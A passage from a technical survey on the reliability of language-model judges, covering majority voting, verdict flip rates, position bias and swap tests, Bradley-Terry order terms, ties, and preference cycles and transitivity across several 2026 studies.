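A developer can reduce noise by running the comparison several times and taking the majority verdict. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict on a pair 80% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise, independently on each run. With three runs, the usual verdict wins if it comes up three times (0.8³ = 0.512) or twice (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total probability of 0.896. The first row of the table continues this calculation, and the other rows repeat it for usual verdicts that come up less often.

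| How often a verdict comes up in one run | Wins with 3 votes | Wins with 5 votes | Wins with 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |

The less consistent a judge's verdicts are, the more votes it takes for the majority to reliably match the judge's most common verdict. If that verdict comes up only 55% of the time, it takes about 270 votes for the majority to match it 95% of the time.

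Yagubyan's results follow this pattern. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three votes raised this to about 90%, and taking the majority of 11 raised it to 95%. But for the 15 questions with average flip rates of 10% or more, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The 50-run majority is also uncertain on the closest questions. If 27 of 50 verdicts favor one answer, and the judge's actual chance of preferring it is 54%, another 50 runs would favor the other answer about a quarter of the time.

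Voting finds the judge's usual verdict, so it does not correct a bias that makes that verdict wrong. If the judge picks the better answer in only 30% of single runs, perhaps because the worse one has neater formatting, the majority of 11 runs is right only 8% of the time (last row of the table).

Some judges give very stable verdicts but have a strong position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 pairwise judges and measured how consistently most of them repeated their own verdicts, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, 0.992, and also the strongest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-strongest bias. More votes from either model would add almost nothing, because nearly all of them would be the same.

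### Flips that matter and flips that don't

Yagubyan recommends a first round of 5 to 10 votes, then 20 to 50 on the pairs that remain doubtful. This makes sense for getting a dependable verdict on one particular pair, but for a ranking, the extra votes go to the pairs where a mistake does the least harm.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) makes this argument with the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier three-student example, A's work should beat C's 53% of the time and B's 91%. Two runs of a judge that follows the model perfectly would disagree about A and C about half the time (2 × 0.53 × 0.47), but about A and B only 16% of the time.

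An upset between A and C is almost as likely as the expected result, so it barely changes the estimated strengths. Between A and B, the expected result is about 11 times as likely as an upset. If a judge repeatedly picks B's work, its verdicts probably depend on something other than what the human graders valued.

Brocai and Becker tested this with six small judges on two collections of 200 texts that people had rated. They measured how often each judge gave the same verdict when they swapped the order of the texts, and how closely its final ranking matched the human one. The correlation between consistency and ranking quality was 0.90 for pairs with very different ratings, but only 0.25 for pairs with similar ratings. These correlations rest on just 12 combinations of judge and collection, but the difference is large and in the direction the model predicts.

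Flips on close pairs matter more when most of the candidates are close in quality, as the leading chatbots often are, because the ranking then depends mostly on those pairs.

### Newer judges

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four newer judges ten times each in both formats. The temperature was 0 and the answer order was fixed, so changes in a verdict between runs can't come from reordering the answers. In the pairwise format, each judge compared answers from ten models with those of an older GPT-4 model on two question sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. In the absolute format, each judge scored the ten models' answers to MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10. Ayyagari then measured, for pairs of models, how often the one with the higher score on a question changed between runs.

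The flip rates below are the percentage of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts. This measure gives higher numbers than Yagubyan's (32% instead of 20% in the earlier example).

| Judge | Comparison, Arena-Hard | Comparison, AlpacaEval 2 | Higher score, MT-Bench | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 9.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7.9 |
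| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – | 14.7% | 7.6 |

For every judge, comparisons flipped less often than the order of the scores, but the two formats had different tasks. The comparisons were against old GPT-4 models, and many of the ten models are much better than those, which made the comparisons easy. The order of the scores depended on differences among the ten themselves. A change from a one-point lead to a tie also counts as a flip, and whole-number scores tie often. A fair test would use the same pairs of answers in both formats.

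Gemini's low flip rate for scores is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A judge that gave every answer a 10 would have a flip rate of 0%, and Gemini's average score was 9.6, which means many answers must have had the same score near the top.

On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, so the instability came from a small group of pairs, as in Yagubyan's study.

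Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts were remarkably consistent when repeated, but caching may account for some of that consistency. All four judges ran on Google's cloud, and Ayyagari did not prevent the service from returning stored answers to repeated requests. If it did so more often for Haiku, Haiku would look more consistent than it is.

Norman and colleagues did switch off stored answers. Across 16 judges, the average reliability on repetition was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder collection with objectively correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of about 0.98 on both. Norman and colleagues ran the tests at temperature 0 and suppressed reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so the figures may differ from what a developer would get with normal settings.

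Absolute scoring by newer judges can be just as repeatable when the task is easy to check. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time.

Scores vary more between runs when the judge has to weigh several qualities. *ReFigBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 score 10,000 attempts to rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, and repeated this three times. Each system's average moved by at most 0.4 points, with the best systems averaging in the high 60s. But an individual attempt's score typically varied by about 3.3 points. With that much noise, the judge would put two attempts that truly differ by 2 points in the wrong order about a third of the time.

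### When a judge's verdict contradicts its scores

A judge's scores and pairwise verdicts can each be consistent and still conflict with each other. Wang, Song and colleagues measured how often they conflict on about 10,800 pairs of answers, which the judges both scored from 1 to 5 and compared. They counted a conflict if the answer with the lower score won the comparison, if answers with different scores tied, or if answers with equal scores didn't tie.

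The proposed remedy, TrustJudge, changes both formats. For scoring, the judge uses a 100-point scale, and the program takes the probability-weighted average described in the previous section. For comparisons, the judge sees the pair in both orders, and the program adds up each answer's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives X 60% and Y 30% when X comes first, then X 35% and Y 55% when Y comes first. The usual method would count one win each and record a tie, but TrustJudge picks X because its total is 95 to Y's 85.

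| Judge | Conflicts with whole-number scores | With a simpler average, as in G-Eval | With TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging the probabilities, which G-Eval already did. TrustJudge's own additions lower the rate by at most another 1.6 percentage points. All four judges are from 2024, so current models may have quite different rates.

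TrustJudge also raised the share of comparisons that exactly matched the human-checked verdict, from 79% to 82% for GPT-4o. Breaking ties probably explains part of this gain, because a tie counts as wrong whenever the human-checked verdict has a winner. Consistency between scores and pairwise verdicts is little evidence of accuracy by itself, because a program that derived every verdict from the scores would have no conflicts even if the scores were bad.

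The three kinds of conflict have different implications. If a judge gives two essays a 4 but prefers one of them, it may be detecting a difference too small for a 5-point scale to show. The two results would then be consistent, just as two people can both be 180 centimeters tall to the nearest centimeter even though one is visibly taller.

In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers both by scoring each answer and by comparing the two. The scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, even on a scale of 0 to 100, while the comparisons tied on only 3.9%. At least 55.9% of the pairs were therefore in conflict by TrustJudge's definition.

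In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, one answer had a higher reference rating. GPT-5 picked that answer 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66% when the reference gap was small to 94% when it was large. Its verdicts therefore usually identified the better answer in these pairs, where the scores showed no difference.

In the remaining 520 or so pairs, both the scores and the reference ratings tied. The totals imply that GPT-5 named a winner in at least 60% of these pairs. Some of those winners may reflect real differences that the reference missed, but the result also fits Yagubyan's warning that a comparison can produce a winner without a real difference. A pairwise win is therefore useful evidence when the scores tie, but much weaker than when the scores also differ.

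A conflict is more serious when the answer with the lower score wins the comparison. Noise may still be the cause, which a developer can check by repeating both the scoring and the comparison. If the conflict persists over many runs, the judge is weighing the texts differently when it reads them together than when it reads them alone. It may penalize an essay for lacking a counterargument only when the other essay has one, in which case the pairwise verdict is better. But the score is better if the judge picks the livelier of two explanations and overlooks an error that it penalized when scoring that explanation alone. Someone who knows the subject has to read both texts to tell which result is better.

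## How the order of the two texts changes the verdict

The order in which a judge reads two texts has nothing to do with their quality, so if swapping them changes the verdict, the judge is wrong in at least one order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that a developer can therefore test for order effects without knowing which text is better.

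### The swap test

To run a swap test, a developer gives the judge the same pair twice, once with text X first and once with text Y first.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Same text twice |
| Y | Y | Same text twice |
| X | Y | First slot twice |
| Y | X | Second slot twice |
| Tie | X or Y (or the reverse) | Tie in one order only |
| Tie | Tie | Tie in both orders |

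A pair counts toward the flip rate on swapping if the judge picks the same slot in both orders. Zarei and colleagues also report order disagreement, which adds the pairs that the judge calls a tie in only one order.

A judge that tossed a coin would pick the same slot in both orders on half the pairs. If ties are allowed, the chance level depends on how often the judge uses them (*mimeo*, 2026). A judge that chose at random, calling a tie 80% of the time and picking each text 10% of the time, would agree with itself on 66% of pairs (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

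A flip can also come from noise, since a noisy judge will sometimes change its verdict between the two runs even if order has no effect on it. Noise should produce about as many pairs in which the judge picks the first slot twice as pairs in which it picks the second slot twice, while position bias makes one of the two more common. A single flip rate combines these two counts, so reporting them separately helps distinguish bias from noise.

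When the judge says how strongly it prefers a text, its scores from the two orders can be split into a part due to quality and a part due to the slot. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) counts "first much better" as +2, "first slightly better" as +1, a tie as 0, and preferences for the second text as −1 and −2. Suppose the judge gives +2 when X comes first and 0 when X comes second. The preference for X is half the difference, (2 − 0) / 2 = 1, and the preference for the first slot is half the sum, (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. The method is less accurate at the ends of the scale, because a judge that already gives +2 for quality can't go higher for the slot.

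### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model can include order as one extra number, b. It is easiest to see how in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance. Without an order effect, the log-odds that text i beats text j are the difference between their strengths, s_i − s_j. With one, they are:

- s_i − s_j + b when i comes first
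- s_i − s_j − b when i comes second

A positive b favors the first slot and a negative b favors the second.

Suppose text i is better by 0.4 and b is 0.8. When i comes first, its log-odds of winning are 1.2, so it wins 77% of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds are −0.4, so it wins only 40% of the time, although it is the better text.

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders recovers the strength gap exactly, since (1.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.4, which corresponds to a chance of 0.599. Averaging the two chances instead gives 0.585, which is slightly too low. Half the difference between the log-odds gives the order effect, (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8.

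The error from averaging chances is tiny here, but it grows with the order effect. With the same gap and b = 2, the average is 0.542. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that averaging the chances always pulls the result toward 0.5 but never changes which text is ahead, so it does no harm when only the winner matters.

Averaging the two orders distorts the distances between texts. For three texts with strengths 0, 1 and 2 and an order effect of b = 2, the averaged chances imply a gap of 0.45 between neighbors but 1.05 between the first and the last. The two smaller gaps add up to only 0.90, so no single set of strengths fits all three comparisons. Cai and colleagues note that the misfit is often small in practice, but a very strong order effect can make the judge appear almost insensitive to quality. In a simulation in *OSCAR* (2026), a model without an order term estimated a judge's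 sensitivity to quality at 8% of its true value.

The model also predicts the results of a swap test. In the example with b = 0.8, and with independent noise in each run, the judge picks i twice on 31% of trials (0.77 × 0.40), j twice on 14%, the first slot twice on 46% and the second slot twice on 9%. The ratio of the last two figures, about 5 to 1, depends only on b, not on how close the texts are. Half the natural logarithm of this ratio is b, so a developer can roughly estimate b by counting how often the judge picks each slot twice.

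### Four judges and 200 articles

Zarei and colleagues had four open models summarize 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each judge compared all 1,200 pairs of summaries of the same article in both orders.

Among the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. Zarei and colleagues then set a target of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words in each summary and gave the model the difference from the target, and the model rewrote the summary until it came within 10% of the target. After that, the longer summary won only 57% of the time, and the average difference was about one word.

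The fall from 74% to 57% probably overstates the judges' bias toward length. One model's typical first draft was less than a quarter of the requested length, and judges may well be right to reject a summary that short. The rewriting may also have changed the content.

The order tests used the length-matched summaries and two prompt layouts, with the article either before or after the summaries. The judges had to pick a winner. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each judge picked the same slot in both orders.

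| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Article last: first slot twice | Article last: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

The total flip rates range from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B with the article last to 53% for DeepSeek with the article first, slightly above the 50% expected from choosing at random.

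The judges tended to favor the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes first and the second when it comes last. This slot had the higher figure in seven of the eight settings, although the difference was only one point for GPT-OSS-120B with the article last. DeepSeek strongly favored the first slot in one layout and the second in the other. A developer who moves the source document within the prompt therefore needs to run the swap test again.

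Some of these flips are noise. Zarei and colleagues sent the same prompt several times for 50 of the articles, placing the article at the end of the prompt. About 15% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts changed between runs, so noise could explain more than half of its 24% flip rate in that layout. The nearly equal counts for the two slots fit this explanation. DeepSeek changed only 4% of its verdicts, so order probably caused most of its flips.

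### What an Equal option changes

Zarei and colleagues then let the judges answer "Equal". In six of the eight settings, this made verdicts differ between the two orders more often, if a tie in only one order counts as a difference. With the article first, GPT-5-mini picked the same position in both orders on 13% of pairs, down from 27% without the "Equal" option, but on another 26% it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

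DeepSeek called a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. The tie option must therefore have affected its choices through the wording of the prompt.

In the more successful procedure, the judge also wrote an analysis of each summary on its own, without naming a winner. It then compared the summaries separately on factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, using the same two analyses in both orders. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which there was any disagreement between the two orders.

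| Judge and layout | One overall verdict, forced choice | By criterion, forced choice | By criterion, with analysis and Equal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28 | 74 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 46 | 82 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27 | 40 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 49 | 50 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, article first | 25 | 33 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, article last | 24 | 34 | 12 |
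| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53 | 40 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 33 | 38 | 13 |

The headline result is that combining an Equal option with written analysis reduces disagreement by 44% to 65%. That reduction, the difference between the last two columns, is relative to judging by criterion, which had itself raised disagreement in seven of the eight settings. Compared with a single overall verdict, judging by criterion with both additions reduced disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven settings and increased it in the other.

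Much of the reduction in order disagreement comes from ties. With the full procedure, the judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. When they had to pick a winner in a single overall verdict, they named the same one in both orders on 47% to 76%. A judge that always answered "Equal" would have no order disagreement, but it would never identify the better text.

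Ties were most common on fluency and coherence, where four competent models probably differ little. Median disagreement was 4% for fluency but 43% for informativeness, arguably the most important quality of a fixed-length summary. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so they couldn't check whether the tied summaries were equally good or the consistent winners were better.

### Close calls flip most

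Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. If so, verdicts should flip more often when the two summaries are close in quality. They measured how similar the summaries in each pair were in wording and meaning, and found almost no difference between pairs that flipped and pairs that didn't. But similarity is a poor measure of closeness in quality, because two summaries can be nearly identical except for one wrong number.

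A judge's own estimate of the margin is a better guide to whether reversing the order will change its verdict. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise comparison to rank finance questions by difficulty. Three judges decided which of two questions would take an analyst more effort and rated the margin as close, clear or very clear. They then judged 20,000 of the pairs again in the opposite order. The consensus in the table averages the three judges' verdicts.

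| Stated margin | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 27% | 33% | 44% | 28% |
| Clear | 12% | 17% | 28% | 11% |
| Very clear | 2% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| All pairs | 11% | 14% | 21% | 7% |

These judges compared the difficulty of questions, so the exact rates may not apply to comparisons of answers. But the pattern matches the order term's prediction. With b = 0.8 and a strength gap of 3, the better text wins 98% of the time in the first slot and 90% in the second.

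The flips hardly affected the ranking. When the researchers refitted it on the swapped verdicts, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the original. Questions had about 35 comparisons each on average, and the fit gave a close verdict less than a third of the weight of a clear one.

Flips are also a guide to accuracy, though a limited one. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs that didn't flip and 47% to 51% of those that did. The second range is close to 50% almost by definition, because a judge that reverses its choice is right in one order and wrong in the other. The first range is more informative because it shows that even verdicts that survived the swap were wrong on about a third of these difficult pairs.

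### How the bias differs between judges

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) estimated the order effects of three judges, all of which could call ties, on pairs of summaries from the SummEval collection. Values on the BayesJudge scale are half the size of b, so the table shows double the published estimates of −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35. The last column shows how often each judge would pick the second of two equally good summaries, excluding ties.

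| Judge | First slot twice (pairs) | Second slot twice (pairs) | Order effect b | Picks the second of two equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.22 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.14 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −4.70 | 99% |

Half the logarithm of the ratio between the counts is −0.29 for DeepSeek and −1.16 for GPT-4o-mini, close to the BayesJudge estimates. For Claude Haiku it is −3.3. Haiku's bias is clearly very large, but its exact size is uncertain because Haiku has only one pair in the first column.

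The BayesJudge paper suggests that combining judges with different biases lets the biases cancel. That can't work well with these three judges, because they all favor the text shown second.

Judges differ in which slot they favor. In *The Format is the Filter*, a DeepSeek and a Qwen judge slightly favored the second slot, while a Nemotron judge's choices depended mostly on its preference for the first. Cai and colleagues also found that order effects varied in size and direction across the 21 judges they tested.

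A judge's preference for one slot can vary widely between tasks. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked one slot only 4 percentage points more often than an unbiased judge would. The task, the prompt or both must account for much of the difference from its SummEval result. The least biased judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.2 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.4, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points.

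Those figures are net preferences, which can understate how often the verdict flips. A judge that picks whichever text comes first on 20% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 20% has a net preference of zero but a flip rate of 40%.

Order also changes recent models' verdicts. In *mimeo*, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the question and the experiment, and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro did so on 54% to 79%. These judges could call ties, and some of the disagreement may be noise.

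Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first slot on 21 of 29 questions, whereas it favored the second in BayesJudge and in both of Zarei's layouts. The difference may be another effect of the task, but 21 of 29 is hard to reconcile with the low flip rates in Yagubyan's own study. A judge that keeps picking the same answer when the order is shuffled must pick the first slot about half the time.

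### How DIAL separates order from quality

If X always comes before Y and the judge prefers X with log-odds of 1.2, nobody can tell whether X is better by 1.2 or better by only 0.4 with an order effect of 0.8. Showing the pair in both orders is one way to find out.

Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, and the first-named text always comes first. Adding up the three log-odds gives:

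(s_X − s_Y + b) + (s_Y − s_Z + b) + (s_Z − s_X + b) = 3b

The strengths cancel, leaving only the order effect, although no pair appeared in both orders. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that one can separate order from quality if the comparisons connect all the texts and the order effects around at least one loop of comparisons don't cancel.

In one common design, every new model's answer comes first and a fixed baseline model's answer comes second. The order effect then raises or lowers every new model's apparent strength by the same amount. The new models are still ranked correctly against each other, but because the comparisons form no loops, the data can't show which of them are better than the baseline.

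DIAL gives each judge its own b and its own strengths for the texts, or for the models that wrote them. It fits these the same way the ordinary Bradley-Terry model is fitted. DIAL then looks for the preferences that the judges share and uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust them toward human preferences. This second step is necessary because a judge without position bias can still favor the wrong qualities in a text.

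To test DIAL, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments of chatbot answers, with each comparison in both orders. They then discarded 95% of the judgments that the five most order-sensitive judges had made in one of the two orders. A simpler method that pooled all the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL remained stable. DIAL also remained stable when they added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of its content.

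The model assumes that a judge's order effect is the same for every pair. In simulations where the effect varied, DIAL's error roughly doubled but was still smaller than that of a version without the order term. The model also leaves out ties, which made up 7% to 11% of the judgments, so a judge that calls more ties in one order than in the other would have a bias that DIAL doesn't measure.

This approach works for order because a developer can change the order without changing the texts. A text's length, however, stays the same in every comparison, so ordinary comparisons can't separate a preference for long texts from a preference for good ones, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows.

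### Choosing a remedy

The remedy that takes the least compute is to judge each pair once, in a random order. Over many comparisons, neither model gets an advantage from its position, so this is often good enough for ranking models. But order can still affect the verdict on any particular pair, and this makes the models look closer together than they are.

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the cost, but the second judgment is a better use of money than a second vote in the same order, which reduces only noise. The usual rule of counting conflicting verdicts as a tie would turn 55% of trials into ties in the example with b = 0.8. In *WARP* (2026), a study of answers meant to reflect a population's opinions, Claude Sonnet 4 tied 46% of the pairs. The remaining verdicts are more trustworthy, and in Zarei's study they almost never formed cycles, but in many of the tied pairs one text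 may really be better.

If the provider reveals probabilities, averaging the log-odds from the two orders keeps information that this rule discards. Graded verdicts also keep some of that information, though less precisely. *AgentLens* (2026) used graded verdicts to compare coding agents. For two agents that differed greatly in quality, all five measures favored the same agent in both orders.

A developer can also save money by swapping the order of only the doubtful pairs. If the FrontierFinance rates held elsewhere, swapping would change only about 2% of the very clear verdicts. For open models, *Will the Judge Flip?* offers another way to find the doubtful pairs. It predicts flips from the model's internal activity during a single judgment, and predicts them better than a combination of other signals from the same judgment.

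A tie option also helps show how often the judge rates two texts as equal. A 60–40 split under forced choice could mean that the judge would call no ties, or that it would call half the pairs ties and split the rest 30–20. The BayesJudge paper proves that no amount of forced-choice data can distinguish these cases. But the summary experiment shows that a tie option can increase order disagreement, so it isn't a substitute for swapping the order. Anyone who uses one should also report how often the judge names the same winner in both orders.

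An explicit order term is most useful for rankings, especially when the data contain more comparisons in one order than in the other. Estimating unnecessary terms can make a ranking less accurate. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a model that corrected for both position and length found 79% of the true top items when the simulated judge was unbiased, compared with 86% for the ordinary model. The drop in accuracy should be much smaller with thousands of comparisons and a single order term.

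If a judge picks the second slot 99% of the time, as the estimate for Claude Haiku implies for equally good summaries, each verdict contains very little information about quality. By the p(1 − p) rule from the first section, it adds less than a twentieth as much precision as a verdict from an unbiased judge on the same pair. No correction can recover the missing information, so it is better to change the judge or the prompt.

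Absolute scoring avoids this bias because the judge sees only one text at a time, although the order of the options in a rubric can still affect the score. A developer who finds that the order of the texts strongly affects the verdict and can't change the judge should consider scoring each text separately, unless most pairs would then tie.

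## Whether the verdicts form a consistent ranking

Judging every pair in both orders makes each verdict more trustworthy, but verdicts on different pairs can still contradict one another. If a judge prefers essay A to B, B to C, and C to A, its verdicts form a preference cycle, and no ranking of the three essays agrees with all of them. A transitive judge always prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C, so it produces no cycles.

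### Noise alone makes cycles

A judge can have a clear underlying ranking and still produce cycles, because single verdicts are noisy. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and A beats C 69% of the time.

If the judge compares each pair once, a cycle can form in two ways:

- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.11
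- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.11

The total probability of a cycle is 22%. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. So when texts are this close, a judge with perfectly coherent preferences produces cycles nearly as often as one that tosses a coin. The rate falls to 2% when the texts are far enough apart that A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time.

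Position bias also produces cycles. Suppose three texts are equally good, the judge picks whichever comes first 69% of the time, and the prompts show A before B, B before C, and C before A. The verdicts then form a cycle 36% of the time, compared with 25% if the judge chose at random. A high cycle rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a judge's preferences are incoherent.

### What would show more than noise

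A better test uses the chance that each text wins, which a developer can estimate by repeating every comparison many times. Two conditions then apply to any three texts where A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two chances.

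If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the weak condition requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition requires at least 80%.

A violation of the strong condition rules out the Bradley-Terry model, but the judge may still have a coherent ranking. In Thurstone's example from the first section, B and C are equally good and both are better than A, but C is harder to assess. If B beats A 93% of the time, the strong condition requires C to beat A at least that often. Yet C might win only 75% of the time, because judgments of C are noisier.

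A violation of the weak condition is more serious, because then no ranking can match the judge's usual verdict on every pair. Confirming a violation takes a lot of data. With 100 runs per pair, a text with a true 50% chance of winning will often win 45 or 55 times, so a loop of narrow majorities is only weak evidence of a violation.

Another check is to compare how often the two directions of a cycle occur. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they are equally likely for any three strengths. In the example above, each had probability 0.11. If one direction turns up much more often than the other over many runs, the cycles are not just Bradley-Terry noise.

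*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind. Seven open models repeatedly compared every pair of 50 items, with four prompt versions and each pair shown in both orders. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person whom a runaway car should hit.

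Chawla and colleagues measured how far the judges' choice probabilities fell short of strong transitivity. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 90% of the time, so a rate of 70% is a shortfall of 20 percentage points. They then simulated the average shortfall for a judge with a single ranking and equally noisy choices, without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. They remained significant when the prompt and order were fixed, so changes in prompt or order can't explain the result.

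Some of the violations were true cycles. GPT-OSS-20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The proposed explanation for cyclic verdicts is that a model switches between several coherent rankings. Suppose a judge ranks three essays ABC when it focuses on accuracy, BCA for clarity, and CAB for style, and uses each ranking a third of the time. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Voting theorists have known since the Middle Ages that a group of consistent voters can produce such a cycle.

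In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a model with a single ranking. The extra rankings helped most with half-lives and the runaway car, and little or not at all with city populations and jokes. Jokes are the only task of the four that resembles judging text, so the evidence for multiple rankings is weak for the task most relevant to AI judges. Some of the extra rankings are also persistent mistakes. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, 3rd in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

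### Kendall's coefficient

Kendall's coefficient of consistence is the usual summary of cycles in a complete set of comparisons. It compares the number of cycles among three texts with the largest possible number. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends it to anyone who uses a model to rank people for scarce services, because it requires no correct answers or extra comparisons.

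Each text's number of wins is enough to count the cycles without checking every triple. In any triple without a cycle, exactly one text beats both of the others. A text with w wins beats both members of w(w − 1) / 2 pairs. Summing this over all texts gives the number of triples without a cycle, and the remaining triples are cycles.

For an even number of texts n, the largest possible number of cycles is n(n² − 4) / 24. For an odd number, it is n(n² − 1) / 24. The coefficient is:

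1 − (cycles found) / (largest possible number of cycles)

A value of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as possible.

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) measured the consistency of a judge's verdicts on 80 randomly chosen survey answers while replicating seven political-science studies. Eighty answers make 82,160 triples, of which at most 80 × 6,396 / 24 = 21,320 can be cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The judge produced 639 cycles, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − 639 / 21,320 = 0.970. Random verdicts would produce about 20,540 cycles and a coefficient of 0.04.

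The judge was JEV (version 1.13), the model from the earlier chemistry test. It returns probabilities instead of text. The study also tested two ordinary language models, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, but the coefficient applies only to JEV.

JEV also had little opportunity to make cycles. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated 493 comparisons, it picked the same winner in 98.6% of them. Many of the pairs were probably also easy. In a larger set of comparisons from one of the surveys, in which people explained how interest rates rise and fall, JEV gave the winner more than 95% on 44% of the pairs without a tie. None of those verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. JEV would probably have a lower coefficient on 80 answers of similar quality.

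JEV's probabilities met the weak condition in 98.4% of triples and the strong condition in 80.2%. Denney and DiGiuseppe conclude that JEV is better at identifying the stronger answer than at judging how much stronger it is. That seems right, but the 80.2% figure may overstate the problem, because a shortfall of 1 percentage point counts as a violation just as one of 40 does.

### More cycles among similar models

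*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of cycles in AI judging. It used the instructions from AlpacaEval and answers from 20 models. The judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities.

The study measured inconsistency in two ways. The hard measure is the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts about three models' answers break transitivity. The soft measure uses the size of the preferences. It is the average distance between each of the three preference probabilities and the value that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for it from the other two.

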